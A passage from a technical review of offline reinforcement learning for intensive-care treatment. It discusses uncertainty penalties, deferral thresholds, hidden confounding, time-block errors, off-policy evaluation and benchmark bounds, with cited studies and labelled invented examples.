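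Clinicians may also trust the advice too much. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions, although participants in its experiments chose only whether to treat. The clinicians interviewed for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* worried about legal trouble if they disagreed with a recommendation, especially one stored in the patient's record. That worry could make it hard for them to reject a weakly supported suggestion.

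Clinicians report less trust in AI where data are likely to be scarce. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of 57 acute-care clinicians, 75% said they would trust AI for stable ward patients and 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. Clinicians may already discount advice about the sickest patients. But their caution depends on how severe the illness is, so it offers less protection when a patient looks stable but has an unusual combination of conditions.

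### Choosing the threshold

With a stricter threshold, the program gives advice less often, but the advice it gives should be more reliable. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer questions about medical images, recommends a stricter threshold for advisory tools because clinicians have to check every suggestion. Zhao argues that a policy that abstains at the right times can be worth more than one that always acts.

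Fewer errors in the remaining advice don't guarantee better care. Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions, 900 in familiar states and 100 in rare ones. It makes mistakes in 5% of the familiar cases and 30% of the rare ones, or 75 in total. If it defers all the rare cases to clinicians, its own error rate falls from 7.5% to 5%. But the total number of mistakes, including the clinicians', falls to 65 if clinicians are wrong in 20% of the rare cases and rises to 80 if they are wrong in 35%. The right measure is how patients do under the program and clinicians together, including when clinicians override its advice.

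The threshold should also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Zhao points out that more uncertainty is acceptable for a low-cost message to a patient than for a drug or a device. For sepsis, a hospital might accept weaker evidence for giving a small dose of fluid that doctors can reassess within the hour than for stopping a vasopressor in a patient in shock.

In LaRocco and colleagues' survey, 67.4% of clinicians said they would not allow AI to prescribe without a mechanism that hands over low-confidence cases. Clinicians disagreed on who should set the mechanism's threshold. About 60% chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body representing several groups, and only 5.3% chose the companies that build the systems.

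## Gaps and errors that uncertainty estimates do not detect

Penalizing uncertainty, or deferring when it exceeds a threshold, helps only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the program is wrong. Sometimes the estimate is low even though the program has no data on a patient or treatment. It can also be low when the data are plentiful but misleading, because more records reduce the estimated uncertainty without correcting the error.

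### Confident predictions for unfamiliar patients

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested whether common uncertainty estimates are higher for patients unlike those in the training data. They trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III and 38,072 from eICU, a database from many US hospitals. The methods included dropout, a mean-field Bayesian network and three kinds of ensemble. They scored each type of estimate by the probability that it is higher for a random unfamiliar patient than for a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

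In one test, a randomly chosen input was multiplied by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, to imitate a data error. For most methods, the detection score fell to well below 0.5 as the multiplier grew, when it should have risen, so the corrupted patients tended to get lower uncertainty than the real ones. The exceptions were the Bayesian network, which predicted deaths poorly, and an anchored ensemble, which pulls each network's weights towards a different random point to keep the networks from becoming too similar.

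In another test, models were trained without one group of patients and then tested on that group. The groups included newborns, people with epilepsy or kidney failure, and emergency admissions. The uncertainty estimates clearly distinguished only the newborns from the patients used in training. For emergency admissions in MIMIC-III, the estimates did little better than guessing at this, although the models were much worse at predicting which of these patients would die.

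The inputs may explain part of this failure. They all came from 14 measurements, such as blood pressure, temperature and glucose, and did not include the diagnosis or type of admission. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that many of the excluded patients had data similar to that of the other patients. An uncertainty estimate cannot flag a patient whose inputs look ordinary.

But the estimates also failed when the inputs were clearly different. When Ulmer and colleagues plotted patients from MIMIC-III and eICU together, the two groups hardly overlapped, yet most methods trained on one database did not flag patients from the other. A few did better, but only when trained on MIMIC-III. The best results came from two simple models that ignored the outcome and measured only how unusual a patient's data were. A hospital could run such a model and simple range checks for impossible values alongside its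 treatment program.

### Why networks agree where none has data

A network that predicts death draws a boundary between likely survivors and likely deaths. Its confidence tends to grow with distance from the boundary, even where there are no patients. Suppose that five networks predict the log-odds of death, which is the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, from lactate alone:

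log-odds = b × (lactate − 4)

The five networks have values of b from 0.8 to 1.2. At a lactate of 5, their predicted risks range from 69% to 77%. At a lactate of 14, which few patients reach, they all predict a risk above 99.9%. Their log-odds differ ten times as much at 14 as at 5, but converting them to probabilities hides the disagreement.

Action values usually have no such ceiling, so the results of Ulmer and colleagues may not fully apply to treatment programs. Their tests also varied the patients, not the treatments. But networks with the same design, training method and records can share an error in any kind of prediction. In the invented records, additive models fitted to different samples of patients would all estimate the survival of untreated severe patients at about 0.41. Adding a model that lets the effect of treatment vary with severity would produce disagreement, but adding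 more additive models would not.

A hospital can test whether uncertainty estimates detect a gap by removing every record of one treatment in one group of patients, retraining the program, and checking whether the uncertainty about that treatment rises enough to cover the error. This test works only for treatments that doctors have given, so a good result is encouraging but proves little about a treatment that nobody has tried.

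If the uncertainty estimate is no higher in the gap than elsewhere, penalizing uncertainty does not steer a policy away from the gap. If the estimate is lower there, as it was for the corrupted inputs, the penalty steers the policy toward it. A program planning in a learned simulator would then receive a smaller penalty for driving a simulated patient's measurements to impossible values than for keeping them in a familiar range.

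### When a pessimistic ensemble becomes optimistic

Small choices in how an ensemble learns can also ruin its estimates. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, compared two ways of setting the value that each network should learn to predict. With shared targets, the program merges the networks' values for the next decision into one pessimistic figure, and every network learns from it:

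target = r + γ · (mean of Qⱼ(s′, a′) − standard deviation of Qⱼ(s′, a′))

SAC-N does the same with the minimum. With independent targets, network i learns only from its own value for the next decision, and the program applies the pessimism after training:

targetᵢ = r + γ · Qᵢ(s′, a′)

Ghasemipour and colleagues proved, for extremely wide networks, that shared targets can produce a bonus for uncertainty even though they subtract a penalty at every step. This can happen because learning about one state-action pair also changes a network's estimates for others, sometimes in the opposite direction. When we draw a straight line through two points, for example, raising the left-hand point lowers the line to the right of both. With shared targets, the total penalty for one pair is therefore a weighted sum of the standard deviations of several pairs, and some of the weights can be negative.

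Suppose that two pairs have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6, with weights of 1 and −0.5. The shared penalty is:

1 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1

Subtracting a negative penalty raises the value by 0.1. Independent targets combine the networks' errors before taking the standard deviation. If the errors in the two pairs are unrelated, this gives √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36. A standard deviation can't be negative, so independent targets never produce a bonus.

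Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 small random simulations with linear models and discarded those in which the values might diverge. In 221 of the runs, shared targets gave a bonus to at least one pair. They also tested both methods on a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross a maze, using records of the robot wandering along arbitrary paths. In the largest maze, 64 networks with independent targets scored 72.6 and 71.4 on two data sets, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method they cite. The versions with shared targets could not solve the mazes, although their code differed by only two lines.

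They also tried ensembles that need less computation because their members share most of their weights. One was much like the network that Nguyen and colleagues used on other robot tasks. In the mazes, these ensembles failed with most settings.

Ghasemipour and colleagues found that when the records contained only expert behaviour, even independent networks could need an added term that lowers the values of unrecorded actions, as in conservative Q-learning. They believe that an ensemble can judge an unseen action only from related examples, so it does badly when the data contain no poor choices. Hospital records are often narrow in this way. Disagreement between networks is then least reliable for the treatments that doctors avoid, which the 2021 proposal was meant to deal with. A count of recorded patients doesn't have this weakness.

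### Severity that doctors see but do not record

With hidden confounding there may be no gap at all. Suppose that 10,000 patients have identical records, but half of them look well at the bedside and half look ill. Doctors respond to what they see:

| Appearance | Treatment | Patients | Survivors | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | No | 4,500 | 4,050 | 90% |
| Well | Yes | 500 | 460 | 92% |
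| Ill | No | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Ill | Yes | 4,500 | 2,250 | 50% |

Treatment helps both groups. If doctors treated everyone, 71% of patients would survive, compared with 65% if they treated no one. But the records leave out appearance, so the program can only compare all 5,000 treated patients, of whom 54.2% survived, with all 5,000 untreated ones, of whom 85% survived. Treatment therefore appears to lower survival by about 31 percentage points.

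The standard errors are 0.7 percentage points for treated patients and 0.5 for untreated ones. A hundred times as many records would cut both errors to a tenth but leave the wrong answer unchanged. A penalty on epistemic uncertainty can't correct it, and would slightly favour withholding treatment because that option has the smaller standard error. A deferral rule would not hand the case to a doctor either. If the hospital followed the program, survival would fall from the 69.6% its doctors achieved to 65%.

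The error cannot be detected from these records, only from a trial or a new source of data that captures what the doctors saw. A milder version, in which the information is in the records but missing from the program's state, is easier to find. Liu and colleagues looked for groups of patients in the same state whom doctors had treated differently. In their original states, patients in septic shock received much higher doses of vasopressor than other patients in the same state, so the doctors were probably using information that the state lacked. The check is partly circular, because the definition of septic shock includes having received vasopressors. Liu and colleagues also added the previous 12 hours of treatment to the state, since two patients with the same measurements may be in very different condition if only one is already on treatment.

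### Delphic uncertainty

Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2024), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, tried to measure how far hidden confounding could change an estimate. Very different explanations can reproduce the same recorded data. They call each such explanation a compatible world, which specifies how common each value of a hidden factor is, how doctors' choices depend on it, and how it affects patients and rewards.

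At least two worlds fit the 10,000 records above. In the first, there is no hidden factor and the recorded survival rates are the true effects. The second is the world in the table. If doctors treated everyone, survival would be 54.2% in the first world and 71% in the second. If they treated no one, it would be 85% and 65%, respectively.

Delphic uncertainty is the variation in value between compatible worlds. Pace and colleagues add it to the law of total variance as a third part:

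Var(Q) = E_w[E_θ(Var[Q | θ, w])] + E_w[Var_θ(E[Q | θ, w])] + Var_w(E_θ[E(Q | θ, w)])

Here w is a compatible world and θ stands for the parameters of the value model within it. The three terms are aleatoric, epistemic and delphic uncertainty. Unlimited data would remove epistemic but not delphic uncertainty, which is mechanism-reducible in Young's terms.

The method works as follows:

1. Train several world models. Each infers a hidden factor z from a patient's whole record and uses it to predict the doctors' choices and the later rewards. The models differ in the size of z, the prior and the network design.
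2. Calculate the value of the current policy π in each world, by reweighting the values learned under the doctors' policy β: Q_w(s, a) = E_z[π(a | s) / β_w(a | s, z) · Q_w^β(s, a, z)].
3. Take the variance of these values across the worlds as the delphic uncertainty, u.
4. Subtract λ · u from the training target of an offline method. Pace and colleagues used conservative Q-learning.

The penalty will not always correct the choice. If the two worlds above are equally likely, treatment has an average survival of 0.626 and a delphic variance of 0.007, compared with 0.75 and 0.010 for no treatment. The program would recommend treatment only if λ were above about 42. The disagreement between the worlds is more useful as a warning. Treatment is better in one world and worse in the other, so the records can't show which choice is right, and the program should defer.

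Pace and colleagues first tested the method on a sepsis simulator, where the simulated doctor's treatment choices depended on whether a patient had diabetes, but the program's data omitted that diagnosis. Adding patients reduced epistemic uncertainty but not delphic uncertainty, which rose as the doctor relied more on the hidden diagnosis. Delphic uncertainty was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effect depended on diabetes in the simulator. With strong confounding, the delphic policy did better than conservative Q-learning, batch-constrained Q-learning and imitation of the doctor.

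They then used HiRID, a database of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays, to learn policies for fluids and vasopressors. They hid variables that the hospital had recorded to create confounding that they could check. Γ is the largest factor by which a hidden variable changes the probability of a treatment. In the invented example it is 9, because doctors treated 90% of one group and 10% of the other.

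| Hidden from the program | Γ | Imitating doctors | Conservative Q-learning | With delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Orthopaedic diagnosis | 3.4 | 64.6 | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| All 14 variables | about 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

The 95% intervals extend 0.5 to 1.7 points on either side of these figures. The penalty made no clear difference when confounding was weak but recovered part of the loss when it was strong. Six clinicians who compared the policies' choices without knowing their source also supported the delphic version in the confounded cases.

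The evaluation used the variables that Pace and colleagues had hidden, so it could correct for the confounding they had created, but not for confounding by anything the hospital had never recorded, which is the harder problem in practice. The method also represents all the compatible worlds by a small set of trained models. If none of these models resembles the true world, their estimates may agree and still be wrong, as can happen with the networks in an ensemble.

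### A stroke policy that seemed to beat physicians

Severity can also distort an evaluation through the reward. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied the choice of drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke, using data from 44,894 patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. The program chose among six treatments. Its reward came mainly from the modified Rankin Scale three months later, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. Rhee divided the score by 6 and reversed its sign, so one point on the scale changes the reward by 0.167.

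Rhee estimated the policy's value with fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict the total reward under a finished policy. The policy seemed to outperform the physicians by 0.0069. With an added penalty for patients who deteriorated in the first 72 hours, the gain was 0.0101, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.014. That gain is only about 6% of a point on the scale, but the interval excludes zero.

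Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from information available before treatment, and used the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes as the final reward:

final reward = −(actual score − predicted score) / 6

The prediction explained 70% of the variation in outcomes, so most of the original reward reflected how ill patients were to begin with. When Rhee adjusted the final reward in this way, the gain of 0.0101 became a loss of 0.0065. When Rhee also adjusted the penalty for early deterioration, the gain was 0.0025, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.007. For outcomes after one year, an apparent gain of 0.0133 fell to −0.0004.

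Both policies start with the same patients, so correcting the reward with a prediction made before treatment should shift both values by the same amount. If the evaluation had fully accounted for severity, the difference between the values should therefore have stayed almost the same. Its change suggests that the original evaluation gave the policy credit for differences between patients. One possible reason is that the prediction used 743 features, while the program's state had only 421.

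The invented example shows how the adjustment works and how it can understate a benefit. Suppose a nurse's note recorded how each patient looked, but the program's state left this out. Average survival was 90.2% among patients who looked well and 49% among those who looked ill. Survival was 1.1 percentage points above these averages among treated patients and 1.1 points below them among untreated patients. After the adjustment, treatment appears to save about 2 lives per hundred patients, whereas before it appeared to cause 31 deaths. The true figure is 6 lives saved, and the adjustment understates it because the averages already include part of the treatment's benefit. Rhee estimated that the adjustment in the stroke study removed at most 27% of any real benefit, which would still leave a very small gain. A direct comparison of treatments also found no significant reduction in further strokes.

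The E-value, a standard check for hidden confounding, did not indicate a problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.4, which would normally suggest a robust finding. Rhee notes that the check doesn't cover bias carried by the reward. The conversion Rhee used also depends on the gain divided by its standard error, so a biased estimate gets a higher E-value as it becomes more precise.

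The policy was learned with conservative Q-learning, so pessimism did not prevent the false gain either. Repeating the evaluation with the adjusted reward revealed it. The study covers a single registry, where most patients already received the recommended drugs, so it doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning could improve stroke care elsewhere.

### Treatments that seem to come before their cause

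Programs that divide records into fixed blocks of time can also reverse cause and effect. Suppose a patient's glucose is high at 9:00 and a doctor raises the insulin dose at 9:10. With four-hour blocks, both events fall in the block from 8:00 to 12:00. Researchers often pair the treatments in a block with the measurements from the block before, so that the program can't use information recorded after the treatment. The insulin then appears to respond to the glucose between 4:00 and 8:00, and the high reading at 9:00 appears to result from the insulin.

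*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) measured the effects of grouping data into time blocks for intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. In more than 70% of the cases where a glucose measurement led to a change in insulin, the blocks reversed the order of the two events. This problem was worse with longer blocks but common even with one-hour blocks. Averaging within blocks also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

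To test whether this harms patients, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients and irregular times between decisions. They trained three kinds of program, including conservative Q-learning, on the same records, both with their original timing and grouped into time blocks of various lengths. With four-hour blocks, every program did worse than the policy that produced the records, and up to 60% worse than programs trained on the original timing.

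Fitted Q-evaluation on the blocked data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. It was fitted to the same false sequence of events as the policies, so it made the same error. The effect may be larger or smaller in a hospital, because the simulator set the times between decisions at random, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse.

Sepsis programs usually group data into four-hour blocks, which could reverse the apparent order of events and make a vasopressor look like the cause of the low blood pressure that led a doctor to give it. Sun found in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that policies with one- or two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall. Shorter steps reduce the ordering problem but do not eliminate it. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original times and using a method that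 allows for unequal intervals.

A penalty on epistemic uncertainty would not help when records reverse the order of a treatment and the measurement that prompted it. Thousands of these records look like strong evidence, and resampling them or training more networks on them gives the same answer. To find the problem, a hospital has to use the original timestamps to count how often a treatment and the measurement that prompted it fall in the same time block.

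### What a penalty could have fixed in the 2017 policy

Raghu and colleagues' policy gave lower doses to the most severely ill patients. Whether a penalty would have raised those doses depends on how many such patients had received the lower doses from their doctors.

If hardly any severe patients had received low doses, the policy was extrapolating, and a penalty on uncertainty could have moved it back to the usual doses. For that to work, the uncertainty estimate would have had to rise for low doses in these patients, which isn't guaranteed when an ensemble's networks are similar or share targets. The usual doses would also have needed enough records to look clearly safer. Among patients with SOFA scores above 15, all 25 treatments may have been too rare for that, in which case deferral would have been better.

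If many severe patients had received lower doses, the error may come from comparing patients who were not equally ill. Suppose that doctors gave a high dose to 200 severe patients, of whom 70 survived (35%), and a lower dose to 50 who looked less ill, of whom 25 survived (50%). The standard errors of the survival rates are 0.034 and 0.071. The program would prefer the high dose only if it subtracted more than about 4 standard errors from each estimate. With ten times as many patients, it would have to subtract more than about 13.

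Four-hour blocks could have added to this second problem by making vasopressors look harmful, and a penalty would not have corrected that either. Counting the severely ill patients who received each dose would show whether there were too few to compare. If there were enough, the next step would be to look for signs of severity missing from the 48 measurements and to check the order of events in the original records.

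## Testing whether a policy is safe where the records are thin

Before using a learned policy, a hospital would want to know how many patients would survive under it. Researchers try to estimate this with off-policy evaluation, which uses records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way. But the gap in the records that misleads the learner also affects the test. If every severe patient in the records received treatment, no test on those records can show how such patients do without it. Setting some patients aside for testing doesn't help, because the same doctors treated them.

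### Reweighting the recorded patients

Importance sampling relies on patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. It gives more weight to a patient if doctors rarely made that choice, because this patient has to stand in for many others. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give the weighted version that many sepsis studies use:

V = Σ ρᵢ Gᵢ / Σ ρᵢ

Gᵢ is the total reward for patient i. The weight ρᵢ is the product of one ratio for each of the patient's treatment decisions. Each ratio is the new policy's probability of the recorded treatment divided by the doctors' probability of it. A patient who received even one treatment that the new policy would never choose has a weight of zero.

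Suppose there is one decision and the policy always recommends the same treatment in a given state. In a common state, doctors gave the recommended treatment to 100 of 200 patients, so each of those 100 has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. In another state, they gave it to only one of 100 patients, who has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. If 80 of the 100 patients given the recommended treatment in the common state survived, the policy's estimated survival rate is 87% if the single patient in the other state lived and 53% if that patient died.

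The effective sample size shows how fragile such an estimate is. It is roughly the number of equally weighted patients who would give the same precision:

(Σ ρᵢ)² / Σ ρᵢ² = (100 × 2 + 100)² / (100 × 2² + 100²) = 8.7

The 300 records are therefore equivalent to about nine patients. The problem gets much worse over a series of decisions, because the weights multiply. If doctors agree with the policy 80% of the time, independently at each decision, only 1.8% of patients receive the recommended treatment at all 18 decisions, or about 320 of the 17,898 patients in the 2017 sepsis study. With 50% agreement, we would expect fewer than one.

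A large effective sample size doesn't guarantee a sound estimate, though. In the invented records, a policy that never treats anyone matches the 800 untreated mild patients, who all have equal weights, so the effective sample size is 800. The policy's estimated survival rate is 95%, higher than the doctors' 89.4%. But this estimate leaves out severe patients, because all of them were treated. Only 15% of them would survive without treatment, so the policy's true survival rate is 87%. To catch this error, researchers would have to report how many patients of each severity contribute to the estimate.

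### Predicting the reward instead

Fitted Q-evaluation, the method behind the false gain in the stroke study, uses no weights. For each recorded step, its model learns to predict the recorded reward plus its own estimate for the action the finished policy would choose next. Q-learning instead uses the highest estimate for any next action, which favours overestimates.

If no doctor made that choice in similar patients, the model still has to extrapolate. An evaluation that used the additive model on the invented records would estimate 41% survival among untreated severe patients, as the learner did, so the bad policy would pass.

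Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches. They start with a model's prediction and correct it using the model's weighted errors on recorded patients. In large samples, the estimate is right if either the model or the estimated probabilities of the doctors' treatment choices are right. But where doctors never gave a treatment, there are no recorded outcomes to correct the prediction with.

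### When random treatment scores better than doctors

Luo and colleagues tested how much these choices matter, using the MIMIC-III sepsis data and the usual 25 actions. They compared ten policies on nine measures, across 13 patient groups and three rewards. With five training runs each, this made 17,550 evaluations. Some policies were deliberately naive, such as choosing doses at random, giving no drugs, or giving everyone the maximum dose.

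One of the rewards came from the National Early Warning Score 2, which combines vital signs into a measure of risk. The program lost up to a point at each step depending on the patient's risk, and one more point if the patient died, so scores closer to zero are better. The doctors' recorded average was −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
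| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Deep Q-learning | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |

Random doses scored higher than the doctors and two of the three learned policies shown here under importance sampling. Every policy scored higher than the doctors under the doubly robust method, including giving every patient maximum doses of both drugs. Batch-constrained Q-learning, which avoids rarely used treatments, scored almost the same as giving no drugs. Its fluid doses were nearly as far from the doctors' doses as giving none, which suggests that it mostly recommended very little. This may be the kind of weak treatment that Nambiar and colleagues warned a cautious program might learn.

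Part of the trouble is that researchers have to use another model to estimate how likely doctors were to choose each treatment. Luo and colleagues found that this model tended to be least accurate where its probabilities were smallest. These small probabilities produce the largest weights, so the evaluation depends most on the treatments with the least data. Recalibrating the model, a standard way to make its probabilities more realistic, made the largest weights even larger.

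The ranking also depended on the reward. When only survival counted, learned policies generally did better than naive ones. When the reward was based on the SOFA score, imitating the doctors ranked first more often than any learned policy. These results come from one data set, but they show why comparing policies with random treatment is useful. If random doses appear to beat the doctors, a learned policy's high score on the same test is not evidence that the policy is safe.

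### A benchmark with most of its outcomes filled in

Researchers can run any policy in ICU-Sepsis, a simulated hospital, and calculate its survival rate exactly. This doesn't fully avoid these problems, because the simulator's rules come from the same records, which support only 2,238 of its 17,825 state-action pairs. The simulator also needs a rule for what happens after the other 15,587, and Alif and colleagues studied how much the choice of rule matters.

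By default, ICU-Sepsis uses the mean rule, under which an unsupported treatment has the average effect of the supported treatments in that state. Researchers can also choose the terminate rule, under which any unsupported treatment leads to death. For each policy, Alif and colleagues calculated the survival rate under both rules and the highest rate possible under any assumption about the effects of unsupported treatments.

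| Policy | Terminate rule | Mean rule | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy that uses only supported treatments | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, supported treatments only | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, all treatments allowed | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Clinicians | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

Random treatment appears as good as the clinicians' care under the mean rule, but appears to kill almost everyone under the terminate rule. The clinicians' survival rate also falls by nearly half under the terminate rule, because it treats each of their unusual choices as fatal. Neither rule's figures describe real patients.

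The two rules are more useful together. No outcome is worse than death, so the terminate rule gives a lower bound on a policy's survival rate, whatever unsupported treatments do. An upper bound that needs no assumptions counts every patient given an unsupported treatment as surviving. It equals the lower bound plus the probability that the policy ever uses such a treatment. For the clinicians, that probability is 0.476, so the upper bound is 0.416 + 0.476 = 0.892.

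The mean rule gives a tighter upper bound if unsupported treatments have no hidden benefit. Roughly, this means using an unsupported treatment once and then continuing with the policy is no better on average than using the supported treatments that replace it. A rare treatment that works like the usual ones but adds some risk of death would satisfy this condition, while a good treatment that doctors have overlooked would violate it. The records can't show which kind an unsupported treatment is.

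In the invented records, for example, the survival rate of untreated severe patients could be anything from 0 to 1. If we assume that withholding treatment has no hidden benefit, the range narrows to 0–0.40, which includes the true value of 0.15. But treatment is the only supported option for these patients, so the assumption amounts to saying that doctors are right to treat them all, and it can't be used to test whether they are.

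### Which comparisons the data can settle

Alif and colleagues call a comparison certified if one policy's lower bound is above the other's upper bound. The best policy limited to supported treatments, at 0.875, is certainly better in this benchmark than batch-constrained Q-learning with all treatments allowed, which can't exceed 0.838. But without the no-hidden-benefit assumption, the policy limited to supported treatments is not certified to beat the clinicians, whose upper bound is 0.892, or even random treatment.

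They then trained policies with 20 learning methods on each of 50 sets of simulated clinician records, and compared 50 policies per set. Without the assumption, they could certify 53.5% of all comparisons. Almost all of these were between two policies that never used an unsupported treatment, so the filled-in outcomes made no difference. When at least one policy might use such a treatment, they could certify only 6.6% of comparisons.

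The share rose to 46.3% under the assumption that unsupported treatments had no hidden benefit. When Alif and colleagues instead allowed these treatments a tenth of their largest possible hidden benefit, the share fell to 24.9%, which undid much of the gain. For batch-constrained Q-learning with all treatments allowed, allowing the same fraction would raise survival by only 0.4 percentage points. A difference this small between two policies depends on the choice of rule as much as on the data.

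The benchmark also can't show whether caution about missing experience helps patients. Under the mean rule, every policy that uses unsupported treatments has the same survival rate as some policy that uses only supported ones. Under the terminate rule, an unsupported treatment is never better than a supported one. Avoiding unsupported treatments therefore doesn't lower the best achievable survival rate under either rule, even if some of those treatments would save lives in a real hospital. The results of testing the 2021 proposal on ICU-Sepsis would partly reflect the rule that the benchmark's builders chose.

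### Checking the intervals in known simulators

Alif and colleagues tested whether certified comparisons are correct by using a sepsis simulator, in which the policies' true survival is known. The simulator has 606 states and eight treatments. They built benchmarks from simulated patient stays the way ICU-Sepsis was built, then compared each certified ranking with the policies' true survival.

When the benchmark used the true outcome probabilities for supported treatments, none of the 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong. Of these, 110,330 needed no assumption and were mathematically guaranteed to be correct, so the real test is the other 41,907, which relied on the assumption that there was no hidden benefit. Where Alif and colleagues couldn't certify a ranking, the mean rule was wrong in 60.5% of the comparisons it decided and the terminate rule in 15.7%.

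Another test used artificial decision problems in which the rarely chosen actions had a hidden benefit that made them better than the usual ones. About two-thirds of the rankings that relied on the assumption of no hidden benefit were wrong (2,342 of 3,459). Most of these errors were in rankings that even a moderate hidden benefit would overturn. Among the rankings that could withstand more than half of the largest possible benefit, only 3% were wrong.

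A real benchmark has to estimate the outcomes of supported treatments too. With estimated probabilities, 10.6% of certified comparisons in the sepsis simulator were wrong. Most of the errors were in comparisons between policies that used only supported treatments, so they came from too few patients, not from the filled-in gaps. In one version, built from 2,000 patient stays, a treatment needed only five recorded cases to count as supported, the same threshold as in the AI Clinician. Five cautious methods appeared to beat a sixth in 89 certified comparisons, but the sixth was actually better in all 89. The policies had exploited lucky outcomes in small groups of patients.

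Wider intervals can allow for this sampling error, which is ordinary epistemic uncertainty. Alif and colleagues resampled the simulated stays and widened the intervals accordingly. This reduced errors from 11.0% to 2.4%, but the researchers could then certify only about half of the comparisons. With intervals that had a strict 95% guarantee, they could certify none, because those intervals covered almost the whole range of possible values. With this much data, it is hard to get intervals that are both reliable and informative without further assumptions about how patients respond.

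Merging different patients into one state caused errors that neither kind of interval covers. When Alif and colleagues hid whether patients had diabetes, 43.7% of certified comparisons were wrong, compared with 7.5% when the states kept this information. Hiding glucose as well lowered the error rate to 9.8%, so hiding more measurements doesn't always cause more errors. ICU-Sepsis merges real patients into clusters, and its true error rate is unknown. An interval around a policy's score therefore shows how much the score depends on the missing treatments, but the true score for real patients may lie outside it.

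### A trial on simulated patients

A simulator lets researchers run a finished policy and compare its actual results with what offline evaluation predicted. Frost and colleagues did this in their study of time blocks. Of their 30 virtual diabetes patients, they used 18 for training, six to choose when to stop training, and six for the final test.

Another program set the insulin infusion rates in place of a doctor. It had learned to do this by trial and error in the simulator, and Frost and colleagues stopped its training at about 70–80% of its best performance to leave room for improvement. It made decisions at irregular intervals of ten minutes to two hours, and its behaviour supplied 10 million recorded steps. The researchers trained each offline program 50 times on each version of these records and then ran it 30 times on each of the six test patients, for up to 48 simulated hours.

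With the original times, both conservative Q-learning and a similar method, implicit Q-learning, clearly outperformed the simulated doctor. Two-hour blocks removed this advantage, and four-hour blocks caused the damage described earlier.

Offline evaluation on the blocked records did not detect the harm, so a hospital relying on it could have gone ahead with a trial of a harmful policy. Fitted Q-evaluation was reasonably accurate on the records with their original times, so the problem was how the data represented the decisions.

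This result is encouraging for evaluation on well-prepared data, but it is little evidence about missing treatments. The simulated doctor chose doses partly at random, so the records contained many different doses for similar patients. Fitted Q-evaluation could learn from these, but a hospital's records may include no example of the dose a new policy recommends.

### Looking at individual patients

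Another approach is to look for recommendations that make no clinical sense. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and chose patients for clinicians to examine. They looked for states where the program recommended much more aggressive treatment than usual, and for patients whose predicted outcomes were far better than their actual ones. For each selected patient, they simulated five courses under the program's policy and compared these with the medical notes.

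One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. For a patient in this state, doctors most often gave 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The program recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor, even though the patient had shown signs of fluid in the lungs and was receiving drugs to remove excess fluid. In two of the five simulated courses, the patient left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor. Doctors would normally wean a patient off the drug and watch for problems before letting them leave.

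The recommendation came from very few patients. All six people in that state who had received the recommended treatment survived, compared with 148 of the 161 (92%) who received the usual one. Six cases were just enough to pass the program's threshold of five, so the program recommended the treatment with the higher survival rate.

Allowing for uncertainty would probably have corrected this choice. With a uniform prior, estimated survival is 0.88 for the rare treatment, with a standard deviation of 0.11, and 0.91 for the usual one, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Subtracting one standard deviation from each gives 0.76 and 0.89. This isn't a complete recalculation, because the program's action values also depend on later decisions, but the choice is a real example of the small-sample error that pessimism is meant to fix.

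Ji and colleagues then checked how common the pattern was. In the 100 states where the program's choice was rarest, its recommendation was based on an average of 6.4 cases, compared with 154.5 for the doctors' most common choice. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the program recommended one in 87, often at a high dose. These states covered about a quarter of the training data. The program would thus have overtreated patients whom doctors treated lightly, the opposite of the error in the 2017 policy.

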